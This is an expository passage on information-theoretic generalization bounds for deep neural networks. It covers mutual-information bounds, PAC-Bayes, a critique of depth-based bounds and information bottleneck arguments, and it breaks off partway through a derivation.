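# Information-Theoretic Learning Theory for Deep Networks

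## What a guarantee promises and how information is measured

Information-theoretic learning theory is a branch of statistical learning theory that uses measures of information, chiefly mutual information, to prove limits on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Much of the recent interest concerns deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic and contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) count papers by Russo and Zou in 2016 and by Xu and Raginsky in 2017 as the field's seminal works in their monograph *Generalization Bounds*. The closely related PAC-Bayes approach dates from the late 1990s.

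### Training loss, population loss and the gap

In image classification, an example is an input $X$ (the image) together with its label $Y$. The training set $S$ holds $n$ examples, and training turns $S$ into weights $W$. A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest one gives 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The training loss $L_S(W)$ is the average over the $n$ training examples, and the population loss $L(W)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example. The generalization gap is $L(W) - L_S(W)$. A network that mislabels none of its training images and 14 per cent of new ones has a gap of 14 percentage points.

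We cannot compute the population loss directly because we do not know the distribution that examples come from. To relate it to the training loss, we assume independent sampling, which means that every example, in training or later use, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Near-duplicate photographs in the training set violate this assumption, as does a change of camera between training and use.

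If someone fixes a model before looking at $S$, its training loss is a fair estimate of its population loss. This is generally not true after training, because $W$ depends on $S$. Suppose 1,000 models each answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. Each has a population error rate of 50 per cent, but there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one gets all ten right, so that choosing the best scorer gives a training error of zero.

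(One can of course set examples aside and test on them, which restores the fair estimate. A guarantee computed from the training data alone would save those examples, and it might also explain why the network generalizes, which a test score does not.)

Some guarantees limit the average gap over all the training sets one might have drawn. These are the easiest to prove, but the average gap can be one percentage point even if a procedure generalizes perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and, in the remaining run, memorizes its training set and gets every new example wrong. Other guarantees hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$, where the user picks a small $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound fails in at most 5 per cent of draws. Training is usually also random, for example because of random starting weights, and PAC-Bayes bounds typically average over this randomness.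 Hellström and colleagues use "single-draw" only for bounds on one network from one run. These bounds apply to the network a practitioner has, but they need stronger technical conditions.

### The price of choosing among finitely many models

The simplest guarantee of the $1-\delta$ kind takes only a few lines, here in the form that Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives it. Fix one model $w$ in advance, let losses lie between 0 and 1, and ask how likely it is that the training loss understates the population loss by more than $s$. For any positive $t$,

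$$P\big(L(w)-L_S(w)>s\big)\;\le\; e^{-tns}\,E\big[e^{tn(L(w)-L_S(w))}\big]\;\le\; e^{nt^2/8-tns}.$$

The first step applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$) to the exponential of the gap. In the second step, independence lets the expectation split into a product of $n$ factors, one per example, and Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to $e^{t^2/8}$. Choosing $t=4s$ minimizes the right-hand side and gives Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability by $e^{-2ns^2}$.

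Now let training choose among $M$ models. The chosen one can mislead only if at least one of the $M$ does, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $M e^{-2ns^2}$. This is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $M$ models at once,

$$L(w)\;\le\; L_S(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

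The inequality covers every model, so it covers the one training returns, however training selects it. The allowance depends on the number of models only through $\ln M$, which grows slowly. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance is 0.55 percentage points for a single model and only 1.3 points for a million models.

Deep networks have so many possible settings that even the logarithm of that number is too large for the bound to be informative. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the set of possible networks is finite and the bound applies. A modest image classifier with 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each has at most $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ settings, so $\ln M$ is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 examples, the allowance is about 19, and the bound limits the error rate to about 1,900 per cent. This is true but rules nothing out. Such a bound is vacuous, which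 *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines as an upper limit larger than the loss can ever be. The allowance would drop below 1 only with more than 18 million examples.

### Why counting what a network could fit says little

One fix is to count behaviours instead of weight settings, since many settings label the data identically. Classical theory does this in two main ways. The VC dimension of a class of models is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in the class can match random labels. If either number is small relative to the amount of data, the gap is small for every model in the class.

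Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could work for networks in practical use. They took CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the relabelled images without retuning. The classifier with 1,649,402 weights is one of these networks, a small version of the Inception architecture. The table gives accuracies in per cent for training without data augmentation or weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting.

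| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on the training images and 0.11 per cent on test images.

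Any bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and $n$, and that holds for every data distribution, has the same value for the true and the random labels. With random labels the small Inception network has a gap of about 90 points, so the bound must be at least 0.90, which is too large to be useful for the true labels, where the gap was about 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, roughly a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

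Before this experiment, one could hope to save the classical account by supposing that gradient-based training reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this the effective capacity, as opposed to the nominal capacity, and explain why random labels count against the hope. If the reachable set were small, training on random labels would have ended with a high training error, which it did not. The classical theorems still hold, however. They give conditions for a guarantee that covers all distributions, including the worst one, and do not rule out that a very rich class does well on the distributions people actually meet.

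Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the episode required no rethinking, because an old variant of the union bound already handles it. Before seeing the data, we assign each model $w$ a probability $P(w)$ and allow it a share $\delta P(w)$ of the total failure probability, instead of the equal share $\delta/M$. The same derivation then gives a bound with $\ln(1/P(w))$ in place of $\ln M$, so the bound depends on which model training returns. If $P(w)$ halves with every extra bit in some code fixed in advance, this term is the model's description length.

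This variant does distinguish the two runs. Anyone with the images and a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels can recover the labels, so describing that network takes at least $50{,}000\log_2 10\approx 166{,}000$ bits on average. That alone pushes the allowance above 1, as it should. A network trained on true labels may compress much further, but this has to be measured for the particular network and code. Sterkenburg and colleagues have a point that description length depends on the encoding, and that no theorem guarantees training will find models that are short in a given one. So Wilson seems right that certificates are possible, but why training produces certifiable networks remains an open question. Certificates have become fairly tight. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes within 8 points of the test error on CIFAR-10 by using hidden-layer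 values instead of the weights.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence on one noisy bit

The term $\ln M$ is a crude measure of information, since $\log_2 M$ is the number of bits needed to name one model out of $M$. Information theory refines this measure by accounting for how probable each outcome is and how much that outcome depends on another variable.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin, writes the result as a bit $A$, and sends it through a channel that flips the bit with probability 0.1. The receiver sees $B$. The entropy

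$$H(A)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{1}{P(a)}$$

measures the uncertainty about $A$ beforehand. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and $H(A)=1$ bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible values and reaches it only when all values are equally likely.

After seeing $B$, the receiver still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about $A$. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy $H(A|B)=0.1\log_2 10+0.9\log_2(1/0.9)=0.469$ bits. Mutual information is the reduction:

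$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A|B)=0.531\text{ bits}=0.368\text{ nats}.$$

It is symmetric, so $A$ tells as much about $B$ as $B$ about $A$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Let $P$ be the true joint distribution of $A$ and $B$, which gives probability 0.45 to each of the two matching pairs and 0.05 to each mismatch. Let $Q$ be what the distribution would be if the bits were independent, with probability 0.25 for each of the four pairs. Then $D(P\|Q)=0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2=0.531$ bits, the same number as before, because mutual information is always the KL divergence of the joint distribution from the independent one. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. Here $D(Q\|P)$ is 0.737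 bits, and with a noiseless channel it would be infinite, because mismatches would have positive probability under $Q$ but zero probability under $P$. In PAC-Bayes bounds, as Alquier explains, a KL divergence replaces $\ln M$, which lets the bounds apply to infinitely many models.

Conditional mutual information $I(A;B|C)$ is the information that $A$ and $B$ share for someone who already knows $C$, averaged over the values of $C$. Conditioning can raise or lower mutual information. If $C$ records whether the channel flipped the bit, then $B$ and $C$ together determine $A$, and $I(A;B|C)$ is 1 bit, up from 0.531 without conditioning. If $C$ is a copy of $A$, then $A$ is already known and $I(A;B|C)=0$.

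### Processing cannot add information

Let the receiver pass $B$ on through a second channel of the same kind, which delivers $D$. The end result differs from $A$ with probability 0.18, and $I(A;D)$ comes to 0.320 bits, down from 0.531. The data-processing inequality is the general rule. If $D$ depends on $A$ only by way of $B$, then

$$I(A;D)\le I(A;B).$$

No computation on a signal, deterministic or random, can increase the information it carries about its source. A reversible computation, such as inverting every bit, preserves all of that information. This limit is guaranteed only if the output depends on the source $A$ through the signal $B$ alone. If a receiver also has the record $C$ of the channel's flips, this condition no longer holds, and the receiver can recover $A$ completely.

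These measures can be applied to a trained network's weights, hidden layers, or predictions. The weight information $I(S;W)$ is the mutual information between the training set and the weights that training returns. It is at most $H(W)$, which is at most $\ln M$, so a bound that uses $I(S;W)$ in place of $\ln M$ can be tighter than one based on counting. For a hidden layer, the part of the network up to that layer, called the encoder, turns an input $X$ into a representation $Z$, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information $Z$ retains about the input. The information bottleneck principle is to keep $I(X;Z)$ small and $I(Y;Z)$ large, though by the data-processing inequality $I(Y;Z)$ can never exceed $I(X;Y)$. Weights can also hold information about $S$ that is absent from the predictions, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.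 On inputs chosen independently of training, the predictions depend on $S$ only through $W$, so they carry at most $I(S;W)$ of information about $S$.

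## Bounding the gap by what the weights reveal about the training data

Replacing $\ln M$ with the weight information $I(S;W)$ in the bound for choosing among $M$ models gives the founding result of the field, which began outside machine learning. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied an analyst who computes many statistics from one data set and reports the most striking one. For example, the analyst might measure 2,000 genes in each participant of a weight-loss study and report the gene that correlates best with weight change. Each correlation is right on average, but the reported one tends to be too high, like the score of the best coin-flipping model.

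Let $\phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m)$ be the statistics, $\mu_i$ their expected values and $T$ the index the analyst picks. Russo and Zou proved that

$$\big|E[\phi_T-\mu_T]\big|\le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in each statistic. If the noise is independent and Gaussian and the analyst picks the largest of 2,000, then $I(T;\phi)=\ln 2000=7.6$ nats and the bound is $3.9\sigma$. The true bias is about $3.4\sigma$, and the two approach each other as $m$ grows. Picking at random among the top 100 uses only $\ln 20=3.0$ nats and lowers the bound to $2.4\sigma$. An analyst who settles on a gene in advance uses no information and has no bias.

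Training is a selection of the same kind. The statistics are the training losses of all possible weight settings, and training picks one setting. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, made this connection precise, extended it to infinitely many settings, and arrived at

$$\big|E[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

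The expectation is over training sets and the randomness of training. Russo and Zou's version replaces $I(S;W)$ with the mutual information between $W$ and the list of training losses, which is never larger because the losses are computed from $S$. But $I(S;W)$ is usually easier to work with.

### The derivation

Let $P$ be the joint distribution of a training set $S$ and the weights $W$ learned from it, and let $Q$ be the distribution of pairs formed by matching those weights with an independent training set of the same size. Under $Q$, the weights are independent of the training set they are paired with, so the loss on that set is an unbiased estimate of the population loss and the expected gap is zero. The KL divergence $D(P\|Q)$ equals the mutual information $I(S;W)$. To bound the gap under $P$, we need a way to turn a statement about $Q$ into one about $P$.

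The tool is the variational formula of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $f$ for which $E_Q[e^f]$ is finite,

$$D(P\|Q)\;\ge\;E_P[f]-\ln E_Q[e^{f}].$$

The proof by Hellström and colleagues starts from the distribution $G(x)=Q(x)e^{f(x)}/E_Q[e^f]$, which tilts $Q$ towards outcomes where $f$ is large. Writing out the logarithms gives $D(P\|G)=D(P\|Q)-E_P[f]+\ln E_Q[e^f]$. Since a KL divergence is never negative, $f$ can average much more under $P$ than it typically does under $Q$ only if $P$ and $Q$ are far apart.

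Now let $f=\lambda\,(L(W)-L_S(W))$ for some $\lambda>0$. The formula becomes

$$I(S;W)\;\ge\;\lambda\,E[L(W)-L_S(W)]-\ln E_Q\big[e^{\lambda(L(W)-L_S(W))}\big].$$

To control the last term we assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian. A random variable $V$ is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian if $\ln E[e^{\lambda(V-E[V])}]\le\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$, which means roughly that large deviations are no more likely than for a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any loss between 0 and 1 qualifies with $\sigma=1/2$, by Hoeffding's lemma. Under $Q$ we can treat the weights as fixed, and averaging $n$ independent losses then divides $\sigma^2$ by $n$. The last term is therefore at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2n$, and rearranging gives

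$$E[L(W)-L_S(W)]\;\le\;\frac{I(S;W)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

This holds for every positive $\lambda$, so we choose the one that minimizes the sum of the two terms, $\lambda=\sqrt{2n\,I(S;W)}/\sigma$. The terms are then equal, and their sum is the bound. Repeating the argument with negative $\lambda$ bounds the gap in the other direction.

The expected gap is zero under $Q$ because all examples are assumed to come from one distribution. The division by $n$ comes from their independence. The sub-Gaussian condition limits how large a gap can arise by chance. An error rate always satisfies this condition, but cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimize, has no upper limit and may not. The bound can use a different loss from the one used in training, so one can minimize cross-entropy and bound the error rate. The derivation assumes nothing about the architecture or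 the training algorithm.

### How little information a useful bound allows

For an error rate the bound reads $\sqrt{I(S;W)/2n}$. With 50,000 examples, a limit of 5 percentage points requires

$$I(S;W)\le 2\times 50{,}000\times 0.05^2=250\text{ nats}\approx 361\text{ bits}$$

for the whole training set, or about 0.007 bits per image. Twelve 32-bit weights could store that much, and the small Inception network has 1,649,402. This does not settle the matter, because $I(S;W)$ counts only what the weights reveal about the data. Random starting values that training never changes take up storage without adding to it.

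The bound also implies a minimum for how much the weights reveal about the training set. If a procedure has an average gap of 14 points, that minimum is 1,960 nats. For a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels, the 166,000 bits equal 115,000 nats, so the bound is at least 107 per cent.

Adding training data doesn't always tighten the bound, because $I(S;W)$ also depends on $n$. As Hellström and colleagues stress, the bound goes to zero only if the information grows more slowly than the training set. If the weights contain 0.1 nats of information per training image, the bound stays at 22 percentage points however many images there are.

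Hellström and colleagues derive a variant that can be tighter when the training error is zero. It limits the expected error rate to $2I(S;W)/n$, without the square root. The weights can then contain up to 1,250 nats of information about the training data, instead of 250, while the bound stays within 5 percentage points.

Any other choice based on the training data also counts toward the allowance. If $S$ is used both to choose a configuration $W_1$ and then to train weights $W_2$, the chain rule that Xu and Raginsky apply gives $I(S;W_2)\le I(S;W_1)+I(S;W_2|W_1)$. Choosing among 1,000 configurations adds at most $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ nats, which is small compared with what the training itself may use.

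### Charging for one example at a time

The gap is an average of $n$ terms, each comparing the loss on a fresh example with the loss on one training example $S_i$. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, apply the derivation to each term separately, as if the training set had size one, and get

$$\big|E[L(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,I(W;S_i)}.$$

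For independent examples, this bound is never worse than the original. The chain rule splits $I(S;W)$ into the information that $W$ contains about each example given the earlier ones. Because the examples are independent, this conditioning never decreases a term, so the separate terms $I(W;S_i)$ add up to at most $I(S;W)$. The square root is concave, so the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average.

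The difference can be large. Let $S$ consist of two fair bits and let $W$ record only whether they are equal. Then $W$ contains one bit of information about the pair but none about either bit alone, so the new bound is zero. Zero is the correct value because the training loss is a sum of losses on single examples and depends on the relation between them only through those losses.

For continuous data and weights the gain can be from infinity to something useful. Weights that training computes from continuous data without any randomness can reveal unlimited detail about $S$, which makes $I(S;W)$ infinite. About a single example they reveal much less, because someone who knows only $S_i$ does not know the other $n-1$ examples, and these blur its effect like noise. Bu and colleagues work this out for the simplest learner there is, one that estimates the mean of a Gaussian by the average of $n$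 observations, with squared error as the loss. In one dimension,

$$I(W;S_i)=\frac12\ln\frac{n}{n-1}\approx\frac1{2n}.$$

With 100 observations of variance 1, the true gap is 0.02 and the single-example bound is 0.14, while the original bound is infinite. (Squared error is not sub-Gaussian here, so they use a one-sided version of the condition, which suffices.)

In the other example, the learner picks the direction in the plane that best fits the data. A noisy variant returns this direction 5 per cent of the time and a random direction otherwise. This reduces the true gap to a twentieth of its original size, but $I(S;W)$ stays infinite, and only the single-example bound reflects the change.

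The bound of 0.14 is still seven times the true gap, and this ratio grows with $n$ because the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the true gap like $1/n$. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) derives bounds that shrink like $1/n$ under further conditions, and a matching lower bound.

Bu and colleagues also estimated their bound by training a logistic classifier with two weights on 5,000 independent training sets. The estimate fell with $n$ in much the same way as the true gap. This method does not scale to deep networks because the estimator's error guarantee shrinks like $N^{-2/d}$, where $N$ is the number of training runs and $d$ is the number of weights plus the size of one example. At 1.6 million weights, extra runs would hardly improve the guarantee.

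Hellström and colleagues point out another weakness that the refinement doesn't fix. Mutual information ignores how similar two weight settings are, so a nat in the tenth decimal place of a weight adds as much to the bound as a nat that changes predictions. Chaining addresses this by dividing the weight space into ever finer cells and discounting the information at each finer level by a further factor of two. The basic version needs a weight space of limited size.

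Data augmentation, which adds rotated or shifted copies of the training images, raises a further difficulty because the altered images no longer follow the original distribution. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) extends both bounds to this case. Its bound has one term for the shift in distribution, one for the information the weights hold about the data, and one for sensitivity to the particular alterations drawn. Stronger augmentation lowers the information term but raises the other two, which fits the common experience that mild augmentation helps and extreme augmentation hurts. In experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, two benchmarks of small greyscale images, slight rotations and shifts reduced the information.

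### Mutual information as the cost under the best prior

A PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior, a distribution $Q_W$ over weights that someone fixes before seeing the data. Training returns another distribution over weights, the posterior $P_{W|S}$, and one draws a network from it. (Despite the names, neither has to follow Bayes' rule.) The derivation above works equally well if the mismatched pairs take their weights from $Q_W$. The term under the root is then the expected KL divergence of posterior from prior, and it splits in two:

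$$E_S\big[D(P_{W|S}\|Q_W)\big]=I(S;W)+D(P_W\|Q_W).$$

Here $P_W$ is the distribution of trained weights over all training sets one might have drawn. The identity follows from writing $\ln\frac{P(w|s)}{Q(w)}$ as $\ln\frac{P(w|s)}{P(w)}+\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$ and averaging. The first term averages to the mutual information, and the second to a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when $Q_W=P_W$. Mutual information is therefore the expected KL divergence under the best possible prior. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) makes the same observation and derives both families of bounds from a single inequality.

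Nobody can use the best prior, $P_W$, because it depends on the unknown data distribution. Any other prior gives a larger KL divergence on average, but we can compute that divergence for a given training set, and computed certificates for neural networks rely on this. For example, suppose the posterior is the trained weights plus Gaussian noise, and the prior is the same noise around some fixed point. The KL divergence is then the squared distance between the two centres, divided by twice the noise variance. If the divergence is limited to 250 nats, training can move the weights a total distance of about 22 noise standard deviations from that point. Spread evenly over 1,649,402 weights, that is under 2 per cent of a standard deviation for each. The noise therefore has to be large relative to the movement of each weight, and the network has to keep working with that noise added.

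Xu and Raginsky also turned the identity into a learning rule. They minimize the expected training loss plus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence of the weight distribution from the prior $Q$. The solution is the Gibbs algorithm, which draws weights $w$ with probability proportional to $Q(w)e^{-\beta L_S(w)}$, the same tilting as in the proof of the variational formula. For losses between 0 and 1, its expected gap is at most $\beta/2n$. With 50,000 examples and $\beta=5{,}000$ that is 5 points, even though at this setting one extra percentage point of training error makes a network $e^{50}$ times less likely relative to the prior. An algorithm can therefore fit the data closely and still have a guarantee. The difficulty is choosing a prior that gives a good network $w$ enough probability, because the expected population loss can exceed that network's by up to $\ln(1/Q(w))/\beta+\beta/2n$. If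 the prior gives it a probability of $e^{-250}$, the bound is 10 points.

### What it costs to cover nearly every run

All the bounds so far limit an average over training sets. For a guarantee that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$, Hellström and colleagues give the PAC-Bayes form

$$E_{W|S}[L(W)]\;\le\;E_{W|S}[L_S(W)]+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\big(D(P_{W|S}\|Q_W)+\ln(\sqrt n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

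The bound still averages over the randomness of training. The KL term now depends on the particular training set, so the best $\lambda$ does too, but the old proof works only if $\lambda$ is chosen in advance. Working with the square of the gap avoids choosing $\lambda$ but adds the $\ln\sqrt n$ term. For $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\ln\sqrt n$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$ together add 8.4 nats, so a KL term of 250 nats gives a bound of 5.1 points instead of 5.0.

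The surcharge is far larger if all we know is the average $I(S;W)$. Xu and Raginsky show that the gap then stays below

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{I(S;W)}{\delta}+\ln\frac2\delta\right)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their proof considers $1/\delta$ independent training runs and a monitor who picks out the one with the largest gap. If a single run failed more often than $\delta$, the worst of these runs would fail more than half the time. But the information in all of them together is only $1/\delta$ times that in one, plus a little for the monitor's choice, and this limits the worst gap. At 250 nats and $\delta=0.05$ the result is 45 points. To get back to 5 points, the weights could reveal only 2.9 nats about the training set.

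Some such loss is unavoidable. Suppose a procedure ignores its data in 19 runs out of 20 and stores 5,000 nats of it in the remaining one. The average is 250 nats, and you can't tell from the average that one run in twenty may overfit badly. Other measures of information, such as maximal leakage, which takes the worst case over training sets, restore the logarithmic dependence on $\delta$. But the maximal leakage of this procedure is about 4,997 nats, which gives a bound of 22 points, so it is little improvement.

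The refinement to single examples cannot give a bound that holds with high probability. Hellström and colleagues cite a counterexample by Harutyunyan and co-workers in which the weights are independent of each training example taken individually, yet the gap is large with substantial probability. The average gap is zero because positive and negative gaps cancel. Pairs of examples are enough to detect the problem, so high-probability bounds based on subsets of two or more examples remain possible.

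Recent work tightens the step from $Q$ to $P$ itself, which the literature calls a change of measure. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, replace the variational formula with the data-processing inequality. They reduce each pair of training set and weights to one bit, which records whether the gap exceeds a threshold $s$. Let $p$ be the probability of this under $P$ and $q$ the probability under $Q$. Processing cannot increase a divergence, so

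$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;I(S;W),$$

and the sub-Gaussian condition gives $q\le 2e^{-ns^2/2\sigma^2}$. In the running example this yields 22 points where Xu and Raginsky's formula gave 45. That improvement is not new, however. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the inequality for KL divergence equals the best one already known, as does the one for the related $\chi^2$ divergence. They also prove that their one-bit comparison is optimal for bounding the probability of a given event from a given divergence, so bounds of this form that use plain mutual information have little room left.

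The gains come with other divergences, among them the Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon divergences. One inequality is entirely new:

$$p\;\le\;\gamma q+E_\gamma(P\|Q),$$

where $E_\gamma$ measures by how much the ratio of $P$ to $Q$ exceeds a chosen level $\gamma$. An older lemma has in its place the probability under $P$ that the ratio exceeds $\gamma$ at all, which is never smaller. For the procedure that memorizes in one run out of twenty, $\gamma=1$ gives a gap below 1 point with a probability of just under 95 per cent, which is close to the truth and far better than 22 points. (The older lemma does as well in this case.) The catch is that $E_\gamma$ depends on the unknown data distribution just as $I(S;W)$ does, so a better inequality does not by itself produce a number for a trained network.

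### Does depth shrink the bound?

Nothing above refers to layers. Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, bring them in and arrive at a striking result. For a network with $K$ hidden layers that each lose information,

$$E[L(W)-L_S(W)]\;\le\;\eta^{K/2}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(S;W)}{n}},\qquad \eta<1.$$

If $\eta$ were 0.5, twenty layers would divide the original bound by about 1,000. Such a reduction would directly explain why deep networks generalize.

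The argument holds the hidden weights fixed, so only the output layer's weights $h$ are learned. Let $T_k$ be the training set as it appears after layer $k$. The Xu–Raginsky bound, applied to $h$ and the final features, has $I(T_K;h)$ under the square root. The argument then uses a strengthened data-processing inequality, which states that if layer $k$ loses information, $I(T_k;h)\le\eta_k I(T_{k-1};h)$ for some $\eta_k<1$. Multiplying the factors for all layers gives $\eta^K$. As evidence that layers lose information, the paper shows that a layer maps some different inputs to the same output if its weight matrix has lower rank than its number of inputs, and it counts convolutional and pooling layers among these.

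That condition is too weak. The merged inputs may be images that never occur, and a layer can discard a great deal without discarding anything that $h$ has learned. Suppose the hidden layers are fixed and training fits $h$ to the final features alone. Then $h$ depends on $S$ only through $T_K$, so $I(S;h)\le I(T_K;h)$. But $T_K$ is computed from $S$, so $I(T_K;h)\le I(S;h)$. The two are therefore equal, and the factors multiply to exactly 1. For example, suppose we add ten layers to the front of a network, each of which drops one input number that is pure noise and that the network never used. All ten meet the rank condition, but they change neither the predictions nor the gap.

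The step that holds the hidden weights fixed has a more basic problem. The proof treats the training examples as independent draws from the data distribution even after conditioning on those weights. But training fits the hidden weights to these same examples, and this dependence produces the gap. If we append an output layer that copies its input and never changes to any network that overfits, then $h$ contains no information about $S$ and the intermediate bound in the proof is zero, but the network overfits as before.

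Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that $\eta<1$. If $\eta$ were 0.999999, a hundred layers would lower the bound by only 0.005 per cent. Zhang, Liu and Tao caution that deeper is not always better, since layers that lose information about the label raise the training loss. But the exponential factor itself does not seem credible for networks trained in the ordinary way.

A weaker statement holds if the hidden layers are trained on other data and then kept fixed. The examples remain independent after conditioning on those layers, and the gap is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(T_K;h)/n}$. The information term measures only what the output layer reveals about the features, regardless of how many weights the layers below it contain.

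## Bounding the gap by what the hidden layers keep of the input

The bounds so far depend on how much information the weights contain about the training set. The information bottleneck approach instead measures how much information the values $Z$ of a hidden layer retain about a single fresh input $X$. Its proponents hope that a network that discards most of the information in each input will be less able to overfit.

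Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the principle in 1999. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, write the objective as

$$\min\; I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where the minimum is over encoders and $\beta>0$ sets the value of information about the label. The encoder groups inputs into cells, and the rest of the network, called the decoder, only has to find the right label for each cell. With fewer cells, each one contains more training examples. If every image determines its label and ten classes are equally common, the most compressed representation that keeps everything about the label is the label itself, at $\log_2 10=3.3$ bits. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits.

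Both terms refer to a fresh input passing through one particular encoder. If the encoder is deterministic, it adds no randomness, so $I(X;Z)$ equals the entropy $H(Z)$. Whether ordinary training lowers $I(X;Z)$ is a separate, disputed question.

### Counting cells gives an exponential bound

Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby conjectured in 2019 that this kind of compression limits the generalization gap. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, state the conjecture as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

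$$L(W)-L_S(W)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)}+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The reasoning again uses the union bound. A representation with $I$ bits of information about the input distinguishes roughly $2^I$ cells. With two classes, a decoder gives each cell one of two labels, so there are $M=2^{2^I}$ decoders, and $\ln M$ is proportional to $2^I$. At 3.3 bits, with 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 1.2 percentage points. But each additional bit doubles the number of examples needed, and the bound is informative only while $I(X;Z)$ is below about $\log_2 2n$, or 16.6 bits here. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) gives the same threshold and treats the exponential dependence as an established result.

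It was not established, because the count of $2^I$ cells is unreliable. The usual defence of the count treats an image as a long sequence of patches. In a long enough sequence, nearly all the outcomes that occur are about equally likely, so only about $2^{H(X)}$ of them matter. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues object that this holds only in the limit of ever longer sequences, where $H(X)$ also grows without limit, whereas the inputs of a learning problem have a fixed size.

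Suppose the input is 0 nine times out of ten, and otherwise one of 40,600 equally likely rare values. Its entropy is 2 bits, so the formula counts four cells. Each rare value has a fixed label chosen by a coin flip, and the network memorizes the labels it has seen and answers 0 elsewhere. After 50,000 examples it has seen only about 12 per cent of the rare values, and the gap is 4.4 points, while the conjectured bound with $Z=X$ is 0.9 points. The conjecture therefore fails as stated, even when the encoder is not trained.

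Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a weaker statement that does hold for a fixed encoder and two classes. They set aside all values with probability below $2^{-H/\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the entropy of whatever the decoder receives. By Markov's inequality, these rare values have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and at most $2^{H/\varepsilon}$ values remain. A union bound over the ways to label the remaining values then shows that the gap stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

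$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2^{6H/\varepsilon}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

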